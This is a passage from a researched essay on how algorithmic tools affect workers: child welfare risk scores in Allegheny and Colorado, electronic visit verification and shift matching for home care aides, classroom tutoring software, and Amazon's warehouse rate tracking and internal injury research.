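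The county commissioned that evaluation from researchers at Stanford. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary, the researchers found that the tool made decisions to investigate more accurate but may have made decisions not to investigate slightly less accurate. It did not reduce the number of investigations. It narrowed the racial gap in investigation rates but possibly widened the racial gap in accuracy. The ethics review also drew criticism from the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, an advocacy group whose articles *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022) cites. In one of them, the group asked whether the review was itself ethical.

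The county also gave outside researchers its data and let them sit with its staff, which few agencies do. Much of the evidence against the tool exists because of this openness.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

A risk score could protect children even if it frustrated workers. Grimon and Mills tested whether a score protected children in a trial in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022. They randomly assigned the families of 4,681 children to two groups. When social workers discussed a family in the first group, they could see a score from 1 to 20. For the second group, the same screen showed no score. Families stayed in their group if someone reported them again. Grimon and Mills then tracked the children through statewide hospital records.

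As in Allegheny, the score predicted placement in foster care within two years, but the county used it differently. Teams of about five people discussed each report and had to decide unanimously. They could ignore the score, though their notes show that they consulted it in at least 73% of cases. Workers knew that the model used no information about the current allegation, and their training before the trial included examples of cases in which following the score would be a mistake.

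Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or 0.034 fewer per child. If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, and the corresponding probability was about 5%. Grimon and Mills had registered the six measures in advance, but not this way of combining them. All six fell. This is fairly good evidence of a benefit, though a second trial could overturn it. The trial is also part of a research programme led by two of the Allegheny tool's developers.

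Teams that saw a score did not investigate more families overall, or more families with high scores, but they seem to have chosen better on other grounds. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen a score, compared with 6% when it had not. Teams with a score also wrote more about who was in the family and what had changed recently. Grimon and Mills suggest that workers with a score needed less effort to piece together a family's history, so they could give more attention to the current allegation.

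If that is right, a score can help people answer a question it was not designed for. The Allegheny screeners may have been right that placement within two years differs from danger today, but wrong to conclude that the score was no use to them.

The findings on disparities are weaker. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income shrank by an estimated 50% to 80%, but none of these changes was statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result, which Grimon and Mills traced to a programming error and corrected. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children, while teams with the tool investigated both at similar rates. The trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23.

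### Whose needs should count?

Suppose a risk score prevents injuries to children but makes social workers' jobs worse. The agency's target then includes preventing those injuries, which most people would put ahead of a social worker's convenience. Knowing that the score overrides a worker's need is therefore not enough to decide whether the agency should use it.

Much of what the Allegheny workers wanted would have protected children too. In one case the score appeared to be high mainly because the data included a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. If the workers had followed the score, an investigator would have spent time on that family instead of one where a child was in danger. Workers need a valid score, an understanding of what goes into it, and someone who takes their corrections seriously. The child also needs workers to have these things, so an agency can't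 justify withholding them by appealing to the child's interests.

Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had relied on the score alone and investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favoured the score, workers who were free to use it as they saw fit did about as well or better. The score alone would also have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income families. Requiring investigations above a threshold score would have added little. These are estimates, because the trial had no group in which the score alone decided, but they don't support pressing workers to agree with it.

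Workers can also use discretion badly. In Colorado, the teams that investigated so many low-risk Black children were working without a score. An agency therefore has good reason to examine disagreements with the score. A monthly count of disagreements can't show whether a screener knew that the father was in jail or was prejudiced, but reading a sample of the cases could.

Meeting some needs, such as relief from tedious tasks, protects only the worker. Allegheny supervisors found it tedious to write a reason each time they overruled a mandatory investigation. The task is fair if someone reads the reasons and uses them to correct the model, because the child may then benefit. Workers doubted that anyone did, and if they were right, writing the reasons had no benefit.

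The trial allows a rough estimate of the benefit if a tool does take up workers' time. The score reduced injury admissions by 0.034 per child, or about one admission for every 29 children. Discussions did not get significantly longer, but suppose the score had added five minutes to each discussion by a team of five. The children in the trial averaged 2.2 reports each, so preventing one admission would have taken at most 27 hours of staff time. That seems well worth it, but it is a reason for the agency to pay for those hours rather than expect social workers to fit them into a day that is already full.

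Caseworkers' need for a bearable workload can conflict with a child's need for help. One Allegheny supervisor decided not to investigate a family with a score of 13, reasoning that caseworkers already had enough to do, but the child in that family may have needed a visit. The agency could have met both needs by hiring more caseworkers. If it cannot afford to, I would prioritise a child in serious danger over caseworkers' workload, but the agency should then admit that its staff are overburdened because of its budget.

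Parents are also clients of child welfare agencies. An investigation can be intrusive and traumatic, and about 37% of American children experience one before adulthood. A tool that leads to more investigations may protect some children while harming families where nothing was wrong.

### Where the tools stand

Twenty-six US states had considered predictive tools for child welfare by 2021, according to an American Civil Liberties Union survey cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023). Oregon dropped its tool in 2022. Danish agencies have adopted similar risk scores, according to the 2026 paper on failure loops, but the paper gives no results for them.

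The Allegheny tool has lasted longer than most. Cheng and colleagues called it the most prominent predictive tool in use in 2022, and in February 2026 Grimon and Mills still listed Pennsylvania, Colorado and California among the states where counties had introduced scores from its developers. The Colorado county made its score available for all families when the trial ended. Los Angeles County dropped a private company's model after a brief trial because of its high error rate and secrecy. By 2022, the county was introducing a new model from the team that built Allegheny's.

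## Whom do home care and classroom tools serve?

Allegheny County bought its risk score for hotline screeners to use, even though it hardly consulted them. Developers of home care and classroom software have more often designed it for agencies, insurers, patients or pupils, even though aides and teachers have to work with it.

### Who pays an aide, and for what

The United States has 3.5 million home care workers, whose median pay is $14.15 an hour, according to *Wage Theft and Technology in the Home Care Context* (Ming, Gong and colleagues, 2024). Home health aides give the same everyday help as other aides, but they also do some clinical tasks, such as checking vital signs, under the supervision of a licensed professional who is usually off site.

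Public programmes pay for about three-quarters of this care. The largest is Medicaid, which the federal government and the states run for people on low incomes. Typically, an insurer managing the state's money reimburses an agency for the hours an aide reports, and the agency pays the aide. Some clients choose their own aide instead, and a separate organisation handles the payroll. Either way, the aide reports hours and tasks on a paper timesheet, by entering codes on a telephone, or through an app.

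Only the aide and the client see the visit. The insurer wants proof that it happened, and the agency wants to fill its shifts and have its claims accepted. Neither needs to know whether the aide stayed late because the client was upset. One aide told Ming and colleagues that the office works with "the bureaucracy of it all" while aides work with "the human side".

### What developers have built for aides

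Kuo, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Technological Landscape of Home Health Aides*, searched medical databases up to October 2020 for technology that aides could use in clients' homes. They selected nine studies from 8,643 records. In seven of these, aides were one of several user groups, alongside doctors, nurses, relatives or patients. Six studies described a system without evaluating it, and none of the nine measured long-term effects on aides' work.

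Only one study, from Japan in 2004, was entirely about helping aides. It tested a mobile phone program that shortened the reports they had to write. A randomised trial measured job satisfaction among 32 aides, but the product it tested was an exercise DVD for their elderly clients.

Kuo and colleagues then searched the Apple and Google app stores and found 48 apps for aides to use during visits. Most had more than one function.

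| Function | Number of apps |
|---|---|
| Verifying visits electronically | 29 |
| Clocking in and out | 23 |
| Documenting the work | 22 |
| Task checklist | 19 |
| Messages between aide and agency | 14 |
| Information about the patient | 6 |
| Training and reference material | 5 |
| Messages between aide and patient | 4 |

They counted 25 apps that only monitored aides, four that only supported them and 19 that did both. They classified the apps from their store descriptions, which may not match how agencies use the apps. They also counted notes about the patient as monitoring, though an aide may be glad to have a place to write them. Still, a few doubtful cases can't explain an imbalance this large.

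In earlier studies that Kuo and colleagues cite, aides wanted fairly modest things: to reach a supervisor, to send an abnormal blood pressure reading to someone who would act on it, and to look up a client's condition in a better source than Google. One of the four supporting apps does some of this. The Northern Ireland Social Care Council, a public body, developed it with care providers to offer guidance on clinical tasks and dementia care. Home care agencies made nine of the 48 apps and software companies made 34. Software companies have little reason to build for an aide earning $14 an hour when they can sell to her employer.

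The range has probably widened since. Generations, the journal of the American Society on Aging, describes AI tools that help aides plan meals, move clients safely and track vital signs. The problem extends beyond the United States. *Experiences of Digital Technology for Home Support Workers* (2023), from the research centre CARE, found that home support workers in New Zealand had no voice in the design of their technology, and that the technology often added to their unpaid work. CARE blamed a system in which private companies deliver publicly funded care.

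### Electronic visit verification

The most common function in those apps, electronic visit verification, exists because of the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The Act requires states to verify personal care and home health visits electronically if Medicaid pays for them, and states that do not comply lose some federal money. For each visit, the system has to record the type of service, who gave it, who received it, the date, the place, and when it began and ended. The Act does not require satellite tracking, so a call from the client's landline, for example, can establish the place.

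The aide clocks in on an app when she arrives, and the phone records the time and its GPS position. She ticks off the tasks she has done and clocks out when she leaves. The agency uses the record to work out her pay and to support its claim to the insurer.

There is a good case for checking home care visits. Someone who bills for a visit that never took place has stolen public money and may have left a disabled person in bed all day. A paper timesheet is easy to invent at the end of the week. With an electronic log, an agency can see at 9:15 that nobody has clocked in and send another aide. An accurate log also protects an honest aide against a false accusation. But the log proves only that a phone was in the right place, not that anyone gave the client a bath, and it cannot stop an agency from falsifying the hours.

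Ming and colleagues heard about the system's faults in interviews with four aides and five experts, and in focus groups that included six more aides. One aide said that when the GPS failed, the hours on her phone often did not reach the agency. Her app could not record a shift that spanned two dates, so on overnight shifts she had to clock out and back in at midnight. The agency once withheld her pay over a timesheet problem without telling her, and she waited two weeks for the money. She began to hand in a paper timesheet as well, to protect herself. A bookkeeper who handled payroll for clients' own aides spent at least an hour a day sorting out gaps in the records.

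These accounts come from a few people in upstate New York, whom Ming and colleagues found through an organisation that campaigns on pay. One of its organisers said that most workers got their money once they complained. Underpayment also predates the software. In a 2008 survey of home care workers in New York City, 83% reported missing overtime premiums and 90% reported working while not clocked in.

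A GPS failure wastes the agency's time as well as the aide's, so the failure itself is not an override, but the agency's rule for dealing with it can be. If the agency withholds the aide's pay until she proves her hours, it avoids the risk of paying for a visit that the insurer refuses to reimburse. It could pay her for the scheduled hours on time and settle the difference later, but then it would carry the risk. The law requires a record of the visit but leaves agencies to decide who waits for the money when the record is wrong.

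Settings that look neutral can also favour the employer. Some time-tracking systems round each entry to the nearest quarter of an hour. Workers who fear a mark for lateness tend to arrive early, so rounding usually shortens their recorded hours. If an aide starts work at 8:53 on 250 days a year and the system records 9:00 each time, the aide loses about 29 hours of pay, or $413 at the median wage.

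The log affects clients too, because an app that tracks an aide in a client's home reveals where the client is. Aides seem to take this seriously. When Ming and her colleagues later asked a group of aides to track their own movements, the only aide who asked to turn off location recording wanted to protect her client's address.

### When aides keep the record

That later study, *Exploring Data-Driven Advocacy in Home Healthcare Work* (Ming, Tolera and colleagues, 2025), tested a tool that lets aides keep records and scrutinise their employer, rather than the reverse. The researchers worked with 11 aides and 15 advocates in New York State. They adapted WeClock, an open-source phone app that tracks location and working time and lets workers keep a journal. In the main trial, aides used it for four to eight weeks and could also upload timesheets and payslips.

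The app revealed two problems with pay. For one aide, the hours in the app, her employer's records and her payslip differed by roughly 30 minutes. Another noticed while uploading her payslips that her agency had not paid her overtime for a holiday. The journals also recorded fares and extra time that no verification app would log. In 138 entries, aides reported paying for a bus or taxi 36 times and arriving early or leaving late 19 times.

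Half an hour's pay is about $7 at the median wage, which is not enough to interest a lawyer. If each of 3,000 aides at a large agency lost that much, they would lose 1,500 hours' pay in total, or more than $21,000. Advocates therefore cared most about combined figures, and one thought they would need data from hundreds of workers to represent the region. A lawyer in the 2024 study expected employers to obey the law more closely if they knew aides could keep precise records.

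Several aides doubted that a record would help them if they acted alone. "I can't defend myself", one said, adding that she would need somebody to back her. An organiser worried that workers who had reported a problem would feel they had done their part and would not picket or strike.

The aides' app had some of the same faults as the employers' apps. Poor internet connections made the location data imprecise, and one aide's working hours appeared late and too short. The researchers had to ask aides to confirm their hours, which added to their work. Better engineering might fix these faults for both aides and employers.

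The two kinds of app differ most in who can use the record, and against whom. When an aide writes in her journal that she ran an errand for a client, she has evidence of unpaid work, but her agency could use the same entry as evidence that she broke a rule, since some agencies tell aides not to do extra things for clients. One aide feared that "saying what we're doing extra might get a person fired". Most aides were still happy to share their data with the advocates, and some wanted their employers to see it.

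### Shift matching

The verification log describes a visit after the aide has accepted it, but shift-matching software determines which visits she hears about. HHAeXchange lists availability, compatibility, geography, skills and language among the factors a coordinator has to weigh. A program's ranking of the aides depends on how much weight it gives each factor.

Suppose an agency has a four-hour shift to fill and pays $16 an hour, with time and a half after 40 hours a week. Rosa lives ten minutes from the client and has already worked 38 hours. Dana lives 40 minutes away and has worked 20.

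| | Rosa | Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the shift to the agency | $80 | $64 |
| Travel from home and back, unpaid | 20 minutes | 80 minutes |
| Pay per hour, counting travel | $18.46 | $12.00 |

A program that minimises wages picks Dana and saves the agency $16. Dana may still want the shift, because she is short of hours. But the objective does not count her 80 minutes on the bus, so if Rosa also wants the work, the program has picked the match that wastes more of the aides' time. The agency could include travel time in the ranking or help pay for the travel. One aide in the 2025 study suggested a stipend for visits to remote clients.

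Aides and their advocates do not object to better matching. An organiser told Ming and colleagues that improving it would reduce turnover and give clients better care. Another described aides who see four or five clients a day just to get full-time hours. Software that put those visits close together would help the aide, and the agency would pay for less travel between clients.

Matching tools can also differ in purpose. PHI's *Making the Right Match* (2025) evaluates Carina, a non-profit website that Washington State uses for clients who hire their own aides. Carina's stated aim is to help home care workers find good jobs. It is a useful comparison for a vendor's product because the two can match the same people but have different measures of success.

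The software may keep managing an aide after she accepts a shift. Fairwork, an Oxford-based research project on platform work, describes American apps for elderly care that reschedule shifts and warn a worker when her phone is too far from the next client for her to arrive on time. The warning helps if she has lost track of the time, but if she is late because her last client fell, she needs to reach a person, and automated scheduling may have removed the coordinator she used to call.

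Aides can hardly contest a ranking they do not know about. The home care workers Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues interviewed did not understand how AI systems might use their data or why the systems would keep it. They wanted new regulation and a democratic say in how agencies use AI. These demands go well beyond an explanation of the score.

### Robots, sensors and paid hours

Robots could help with the care work that strains people's backs. *Caregivers' use of robots and their effect on work environment* (Persson, Redmalm and Iversen, 2022) reviews 27 papers from 2000 to 2020 on robots in care settings, not only private homes. It found that robots could improve the quality of work, but could also add to caregivers' workload and seldom saved time. Kawakami and colleagues cite the review as evidence of failure and mostly stress the extra work.

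Much of that work comes from supporting the robot. *Socially assistive robots and meaningful work* discusses robotic arms that feed or wash elderly people, or help them move. The arm does the physical task, but a caregiver still has to supervise, assist the client and deal with breakdowns. *Robots in Assisted Living Facilities* reviewed 69 studies, 27 of which relied on researchers, nursing staff or relatives to run the sessions. Researchers in this field often cite the shortage of caregivers as a reason for their work, but few examined how the robots affected caregivers' jobs.

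The best evidence of a benefit comes from Japan. The Shorenstein Asia-Pacific Research Center's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality* describes a study of about 860 nursing homes, based on a 2017 survey. Homes that buy robots may differ from other homes, so the researchers used differences in how generously prefectures subsidised robots. Homes that adopted robots had fewer problems keeping staff and employed 28% more care workers and 39% more nurses. This method works only if the subsidies affected staffing solely through the robots, which is plausible but hard to prove.

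All the extra jobs were non-regular, meaning flexible and often part-time. An earlier version of the paper, Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka's *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, also found that regular nurses' monthly wages fell, which the researchers considered consistent with a lighter burden. If the nurses worked fewer night shifts, for instance, some would welcome the rest and others would miss the money.

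Residents seem to have gained too, on the whole. In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston found that staff in homes with robots moved towards tasks that need a "human touch", and that these homes used restraints less and had fewer pressure ulcers. But they also report, in a research brief, that robots that help residents move around were associated with more falls.

A nursing home pays its staff for a shift even if a sensor watches the residents for part of it. An aide in a private home could lose paid hours if a payer decides that a client with a sensor needs fewer hours of care. The professional caregivers in *We Are the Dirty Hands* (2026), a study of AI systems that monitor people at home, feared this. They also expected some clients to avoid technology they did not want or could not afford by hiring caregivers "under the table", outside any agency's protection.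 The study distinguishes reducing a caregiver's burden from reducing a caregiver's work. A tool that reduces both can lower the income of someone paid by the hour.

### Who buys tutoring software

Teachers earn a salary, so a tool that saves them an hour does not automatically cost them an hour's pay. More often, their problem is that the software takes up time nobody counts. Companies sell tutoring software to schools and districts, and Kawakami and colleagues report that teachers may have little say in the purchase. Developers have also consulted district administrators instead of teachers.

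A district can judge the software by test scores it already has, but it usually has no record of teachers' extra hours, and most evaluations leave those hours out. The education researcher Wayne Holmes found in 2023 that products for schools mostly automate some part of teaching for the pupil's benefit, while tools meant to help teachers were still largely research prototypes.

Pupils' learning is worth measuring, and an extra hour of a teacher's work may be justified if the pupils learn a great deal more. But a district that sees only the scores cannot judge whether it is. Two products with the same effect on achievement would look equally good, even if one of them added two hours a week to every teacher's work.

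### Thirty pupils at thirty speeds

Tutoring software usually lets each pupil move on after mastering a topic. In a class of 30, one pupil may have reached equations while another is still practising fractions. This suits both pupils while they work alone, but when the teacher wants the class to discuss a problem together, some have not reached the topic yet and others finished it two weeks ago.

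According to Kawakami and colleagues, Holstein and colleagues (2017) and Utterberg Modén and colleagues (2021) both saw this conflict among mathematics teachers using AI tutors. The teachers had to keep the class roughly in step so that pupils could learn from each other. They could hold back the fast pupils, hurry the slow ones or prepare several lessons at once. Each option defeated the purpose of the software or added to the teachers' work, and teachers eventually abandoned the systems.

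This is a less clear-cut override than withheld pay. Self-pacing and class discussion both serve pupils, so the teacher's conflict with the software is partly about how children learn. The teacher's own need is to decide how to teach without preparing everything twice. A developer could meet this need by letting the teacher set a range of topics for pupils to work through at their own speed. Pupils would lose some freedom to move ahead, but the teacher could still hold a discussion.

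Teachers were free to abandon the tutors, which protected them more than most aides can protect themselves from a verification app. But the developers did not necessarily learn anything from this. Districts and developers often blame low use on teachers being too old, uninterested or incompetent, which the education scholar Neil Selwyn called "teacher bashing". A company that accepts this explanation will offer more training and leave the tutors' pacing unchanged.

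Holstein, who co-wrote the failure-loop paper, went on to design smart glasses with teachers. The glasses show the teacher, above each pupil's head, whether that pupil is stuck or has stopped working. In a 2018 classroom experiment, pupils learned more from the tutoring software when their teacher wore the glasses. A tool can therefore serve both teachers and pupils, though the experiment did not measure teachers' workload.

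### When AI saves teachers time

Teachers have saved time by using general chatbots for their own preparation. The Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity, funded a trial in which science teachers of 11- to 13-year-olds planned lessons with or without ChatGPT. Those who used it, with a guide, spent 31% less time planning, saving about 25 minutes a week. In a 2025 Gallup survey, American teachers who used AI at least weekly estimated that it saved them 5.9 hours a week.

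The survey figure is about 14 times the trial's, partly because the survey covers every task a teacher might give to AI, while the trial covered planning for two year groups in one subject. The survey also relies on teachers' guesses about how long the work would have taken without AI, and weekly users are likely to be those who find it helpful. The trial is better evidence that AI saves time, and the survey gives only a rough idea of how much it might save across the whole job.

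Lesson-planning chatbots avoid the conflict over pacing because the teacher decides what to ask for and discards what doesn't fit, and pupils never need to see the software. The teacher also keeps the saved time, at least at first. If the district noticed the savings, it could respond with larger classes or more paperwork, and the tool would then serve the district's budget.

### Asking people who put clients first

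Developers may not be able to avoid most of these problems just by asking aides and teachers what they want, because both groups tend to leave out their own needs in design sessions. Kawakami and colleagues attribute this to the training of service workers, who learn to treat themselves as a "non-person" at work. A vendor can therefore consult aides sincerely, build what they ask for and still produce a tool that does nothing about their pay or the strain on their backs.

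The journals in the 2025 study suggest how this happens. One aide recorded few extra tasks because "I just did everything I usually do". Another said going a little further for clients was "a given", and began to notice the unpaid part only after using the app for a while. Aides ticked "I feel satisfied with my work" in 113 of the 138 entries and "I feel emotionally drained" in one. They may well have been satisfied, but they were also paying their own bus fares, which a survey with a single question about satisfaction would have missed.

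Specific questions work better than general ones. The journal listed possible extras, so an aide who would not have called a taxi fare a problem could still tick it. Designers could likewise ask what time yesterday's visit ended and what the aide paid for. They should repeat the questions after a few weeks, since people notice more once they have started looking. A list of hardships can also suggest complaints to people, so the answers are worth checking against payslips and travel costs where possible.

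Workers may stay silent out of fear as well as habit, and a better questionnaire will not help an aide who thinks she could be fired for answering honestly. Kawakami and colleagues advise researchers to pay workers for their time and to reach them through unions and advocates, because managers who select the participants can influence what they say. The aides in the 2025 study spoke fairly freely to an organisation they already trusted.

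Some workers will put the client first because they want to. An aide choosing between a tool that calms a frightened client and one that saves her ten minutes may choose the first, and a designer should respect that. Her choice does not justify the agency leaving those ten minutes unpaid.

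## What do pace and quality scores do to warehouse and call-centre workers?

An Amazon warehouse worker's scanner records almost every item she handles, so managers can see her pace all day and discipline her for it. In many call centres, software now scores agents on every conversation, and the scores can affect their pay.

### From a scan to a warning

Every product, shelf, container and staff badge in an Amazon warehouse has a barcode. Workers scan their badges to log in. Pickers, who fetch the products customers have ordered, then scan each item as they take it from the shelf. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) describes how the system uses these scans to calculate the time between scans and the number of items a worker handles per hour, which workers call their rate.

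The Senate HELP Committee's majority staff, under chairman Bernie Sanders, wrote *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024) after investigating Amazon for 18 months. Amazon pickers told the staff that they had to pick as many as 450 items an hour. Workers who load small packages into a heat-sealing machine had to seal 600 an hour, or one every six seconds.

The rate is a crude measure of effort. One picker told Cheon that she balanced her rate by fetching plenty of chocolate bars before heavy items such as popcorn machines. A former packer near St Louis had 37 seconds to pack a box, whether it held one item or 30. People who restock stations or train new staff scan very little, so the system shows them as idle unless someone enters their work by hand.

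Each week Amazon compares people who do the same job in the same building, and it may write up the slowest 5%. Repeated write-ups lead to dismissal. If 200 pickers all speed up by a tenth, ten of them are still the slowest 5%. Amazon said in response to the Senate report that it bases its expectations on what each site's team achieves in a given week, adjusted for the season. But if people work faster because they fear a write-up, the team achieves more and the expectation rises.

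In 2020, Amazon wrote up workers in the slowest 5% only if they also worked at half the expected rate or less. The Senate staff could not establish whether that condition still applies. If it does, most slow workers are safe, which would fit Amazon's statement that it dismisses very few people for working too slowly.

Amazon also tracks idle time and counts it once a worker has been inactive without a valid reason for a total of 30 minutes. In December 2023, a worker in a million-square-foot warehouse in Washington State had 48 idle minutes in one morning and explained that they had gone to the restroom several times. The manager excused 14 minutes and issued a written warning for the other 34.

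Many workstations also have games that advance as the worker speeds up. Amazon has said that the games are voluntary and not intended to make people work faster. However, a junior manager showed Senate staff an Amazon program that required her to check that the games were running and credited them with a 20% rise in productivity. Keen workers may be more likely to play, so the games may not have caused the whole rise, but the program makes it clear why managers had to check.

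### When the record is wrong

Cheon followed three online communities of Amazon warehouse workers between 2020 and 2022, and interviewed 16 members by video. Each worked at a different warehouse, and none was a manager. She did not observe work inside a warehouse. People often came to these communities because they were struggling with their rate, so the study is good evidence of how workers deal with the system, but not of how many have trouble with it.

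Nearly all of the workers said that the system's record often didn't match the work they had done. If a conveyor belt stops, a worker's rate drops, and if a scanner logs her out, she appears idle. The system once recorded an hour of one person's work as a break. Managers believed the worker, who thought this was because they were on good terms and that others might have had more trouble.

Managers can edit the records to correct such errors, which gives them a good deal of power over a worker whose numbers look bad. One interviewee said that some managers also hid hours in the system to improve their own figures. Cheon and Erickson found that workers had to satisfy both the software and the manager, whereas other researchers had expected algorithms to take over managers' authority.

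Workers also deliberately make the record differ from the work. Someone with ten copies of a book is supposed to scan one, put it away, scan the shelf and start again. One worker scanned a copy and the shelf ten times in a row, then put all ten away together. A picker printed the barcodes for her items and their shelves so she could scan them at her cart instead of walking to each location. Friends at neighbouring stations scanned an item for each other during restroom trips so the system did not register a gap.

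Cheon and Erickson call these tricks work games, after Burawoy's study of a machine shop. They argue that workers resist and consent at the same time, because with most tricks they fool the software but still accept a high rate as the goal. They count only a few tactics as outright refusal, such as using a fake location to clock in from home.

"Consent" may be too strong a word. Burawoy's machinists could earn a bonus, and he said nobody pushed him to work hard. Amazon workers told the Senate staff they got no bonus for a high rate and feared a write-up for a low one. A picker who inflates her rate may just be trying to keep her job. Inflating it could also hurt her colleagues, since Amazon bases its expectations on what the team appears to achieve.

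### What Amazon's own researchers found

When the pandemic began in March 2020, Amazon stopped writing workers up for slow work and, until May, let them take unlimited unpaid leave. Injury rates in its warehouses fell to 40% below their 2019 level. Amazon set up a research team, Project Soteria, to find out why.

The team analysed 42 possible risk factors for injury, using data on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks. Injury risk rose with the number of items a worker handled per hour and the total weight she lifted. In some warehouses, a worker's risk doubled after her first write-up for speed. Each additional 15 hours of flexible time off was associated with a 15% lower chance of a reported injury.

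These findings have other possible explanations. A sore back may slow a worker down and get her written up before she reports the injury, in which case the injury led to the write-up. A worker with plenty of leave can rest a sore shoulder at home and never report it. Managers also issued more write-ups for behaviour, attendance and safety during the pause, so the threat of discipline did not disappear.

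The team asked Amazon's leaders to keep the pause while it studied the matter further, and to give workers more time off. The leaders refused both requests. According to the team's August 2020 report, they wanted proposals that would reduce injuries without slowing work or delaying deliveries. The team then looked for the highest rates that would not cause more injuries. It calculated that pickers could go from 282 items an hour to 341, but only if Amazon also made several other changes, including full staffing and more than seven times as much unpaid leave.

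Amazon's researchers made four main proposals over the next two years:

| Proposal | Evidence for it | What Amazon did | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the pause on speed write-ups (2020) | Injuries fell during the pause | Refused, then wrote up the slowest 3% for a time before returning to 5% | Productivity and on-time delivery |
| Move pickers to another job for at least a quarter of the shift (2021) | Muscle and joint injuries halved in a pilot | Has some job rotation, but gave the Senate staff no evidence that it came from the pilot | None on record |
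| Limit pickers to 1,940 items per ten-hour shift (about 2021) | Estimated strain on the lower back | Did not adopt a limit | The software could not enforce it |
| Leave 10 to 15 seconds between the robots that bring shelves to pickers (2022) | Injuries rose with pace | Cancelled the pilot | A second team disputed the link |

In the job rotation pilot, the target and the workers' need turned out to be compatible. Pickers slowed from 300 items an hour to 260 at first, but by the end they were working faster than before the pilot.

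The limit of 1,940 items came from another team, Project Elderwand. Pickers averaged 2,398 items a shift, and Senate staff wrote that the limit would have cut the risk of muscle and joint injuries by 19.1%. That figure looks doubtful, because going from 2,398 items to 1,940 is itself a 19.1% cut. Someone may have mistaken the drop in items for a drop in injury risk. The same team estimated that each additional 100 items raised injury risk by 0.7% to 0.9%, so the limit would have reduced the risk by about 3% to 4%.

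Amazon replied that Elderwand's forced breaks had proved ineffective in a pilot. But the team had designed the pilot to measure disruption to operations, and had warned that it would be too small to detect a change in injuries. An Amazon witness later testified that the software could not enforce the limit on picks. That is a good reason to reject the software, but Amazon could also have lowered the rates it expected. Pickers told Senate staff that they had to pick at least 350 items an hour, while the limit works out at about 216.

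### Are faster workers safer?

The second team, Core AI, reanalysed Soteria's data in 2022 and found that faster workers had fewer injuries. It suggested that some people were both slower and more prone to injury, which it called "frailty". The Senate staff said this violated a basic principle of ergonomics, that employers should fit the job to the worker. That is a fair objection about how employers should act, but it doesn't show that Core AI's numbers were wrong.

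Core AI and Soteria could both be right. Suppose the fittest pickers handle 300 items an hour and have 4 injuries a year per 100 workers, while the others handle 200 items and have 6. Amazon then raises everyone's pace by 50 items an hour, and each group's yearly injury rate rises by 1 per 100 workers. The faster group still has the lower rate, 5 against 7, but the higher pace has caused more injuries in both groups.

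To find out how pace affects workers, Amazon would have to compare the same people at different speeds. Core AI could not follow individuals over time, so it could not tell whether some workers were slow because they were already injured. It also had no data on the rates managers expected. A pilot that slowed the robots in some warehouses would have been a much better test, but Core AI advised against it and recommended looking for measures that would not substantially reduce productivity.

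Amazon calls Soteria's analysis unsound and says it never used the analysis. It also points to a case in which Washington State cited the company for hazardous work. After six weeks of testimony, a judge threw out the citations, ruling that the state had not established that the pace was dangerous. Amazon won again on appeal, and in late 2024 the state was planning to take the case further. The ruling counts seriously in Amazon's favour, but it does not establish that the pace was safe.

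The Senate report has weaknesses too. One party's Senate staff wrote it, and they interviewed only 135 of the nearly 500 workers who had come forward. Amazon gave them only eight internal documents about these studies, and no emails. They may have missed good reasons for some of Amazon's decisions, though the company had 18 months to provide those reasons.

### Testing the case for an override

Amazon's refusal to keep the pause on speed write-ups meets all three conditions for an override: a worker need, a design choice against it, and a target behind that choice. Workers need a pace they can bear without injury or constant fear of dismissal, and Soteria's own reports linked write-ups to stress and fear. Amazon could have kept the pause but brought the write-ups back, and the August 2020 report records productivity and delivery times as the reason.

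This would be an override even if Core AI were right about injuries, because fear of losing a job is itself a harm. The evidence is less conclusive for the other proposals. Amazon had a technical objection to Elderwand's software, the evidence on the robots is disputed, and nobody has published the company's reasons for not extending the rotation pilot.

Amazon's main defence is that its deliveries have become faster because it stores products closer to customers and has removed steps along the way, without pushing people harder. If that is right, Amazon could probably have slowed its pickers somewhat and still delivered quickly, though its leaders seem to have been less confident of this in 2020.

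### Injuries since 2020

Amazon promised in 2021 to halve its injury rate by 2025. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025) checks its progress, using the injury records that employers send to the federal safety regulator. The centre belongs to a group of unions that want to organise Amazon's workers, but anyone can check its sums against the public data. Its counts give these rates per 100 full-time workers:

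| Injuries | 2020 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker needed time off | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Worker moved to lighter duties | 3.3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| All recorded injuries | 6.6 | 7.9 | 6.0 |

Each side can choose a comparison that favours its case. The Strategic Organizing Center measures from 2020, when the pandemic had made Amazon's injury rate unusually low, and finds a fall of only 10%. Measured from 2021, the fall is 24%. Amazon emphasises injuries that require time off, which have fallen much further, but over the same period more injured workers stayed on with lighter duties. Lighter duties can be good for someone who needs the full wage and is well enough to work, though they also keep the injury out of the time-off figure.

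Amazon has since published figures for 2025, reporting that recorded injuries fell by 16% in its American warehouses and by 19% in its delivery operations, while the rate of warehouse injuries requiring time off did not change. That would bring the overall rate to about 5 per 100 workers, still well above the promised 3.3.

In 2024, Amazon's warehouses had 5.9 serious injuries per 100 workers, meaning injuries that led to time off or lighter duties, compared with 3.0 at other American warehouses. Amazon prefers to compare itself with warehouses that have more than 1,000 employees, but it employs 79% of the people who work in them, so that comparison group is mostly Amazon itself. It does better in parcel delivery, where it recorded 6.3 injuries per 100 workers in 2023 against an industry average of 9.7.

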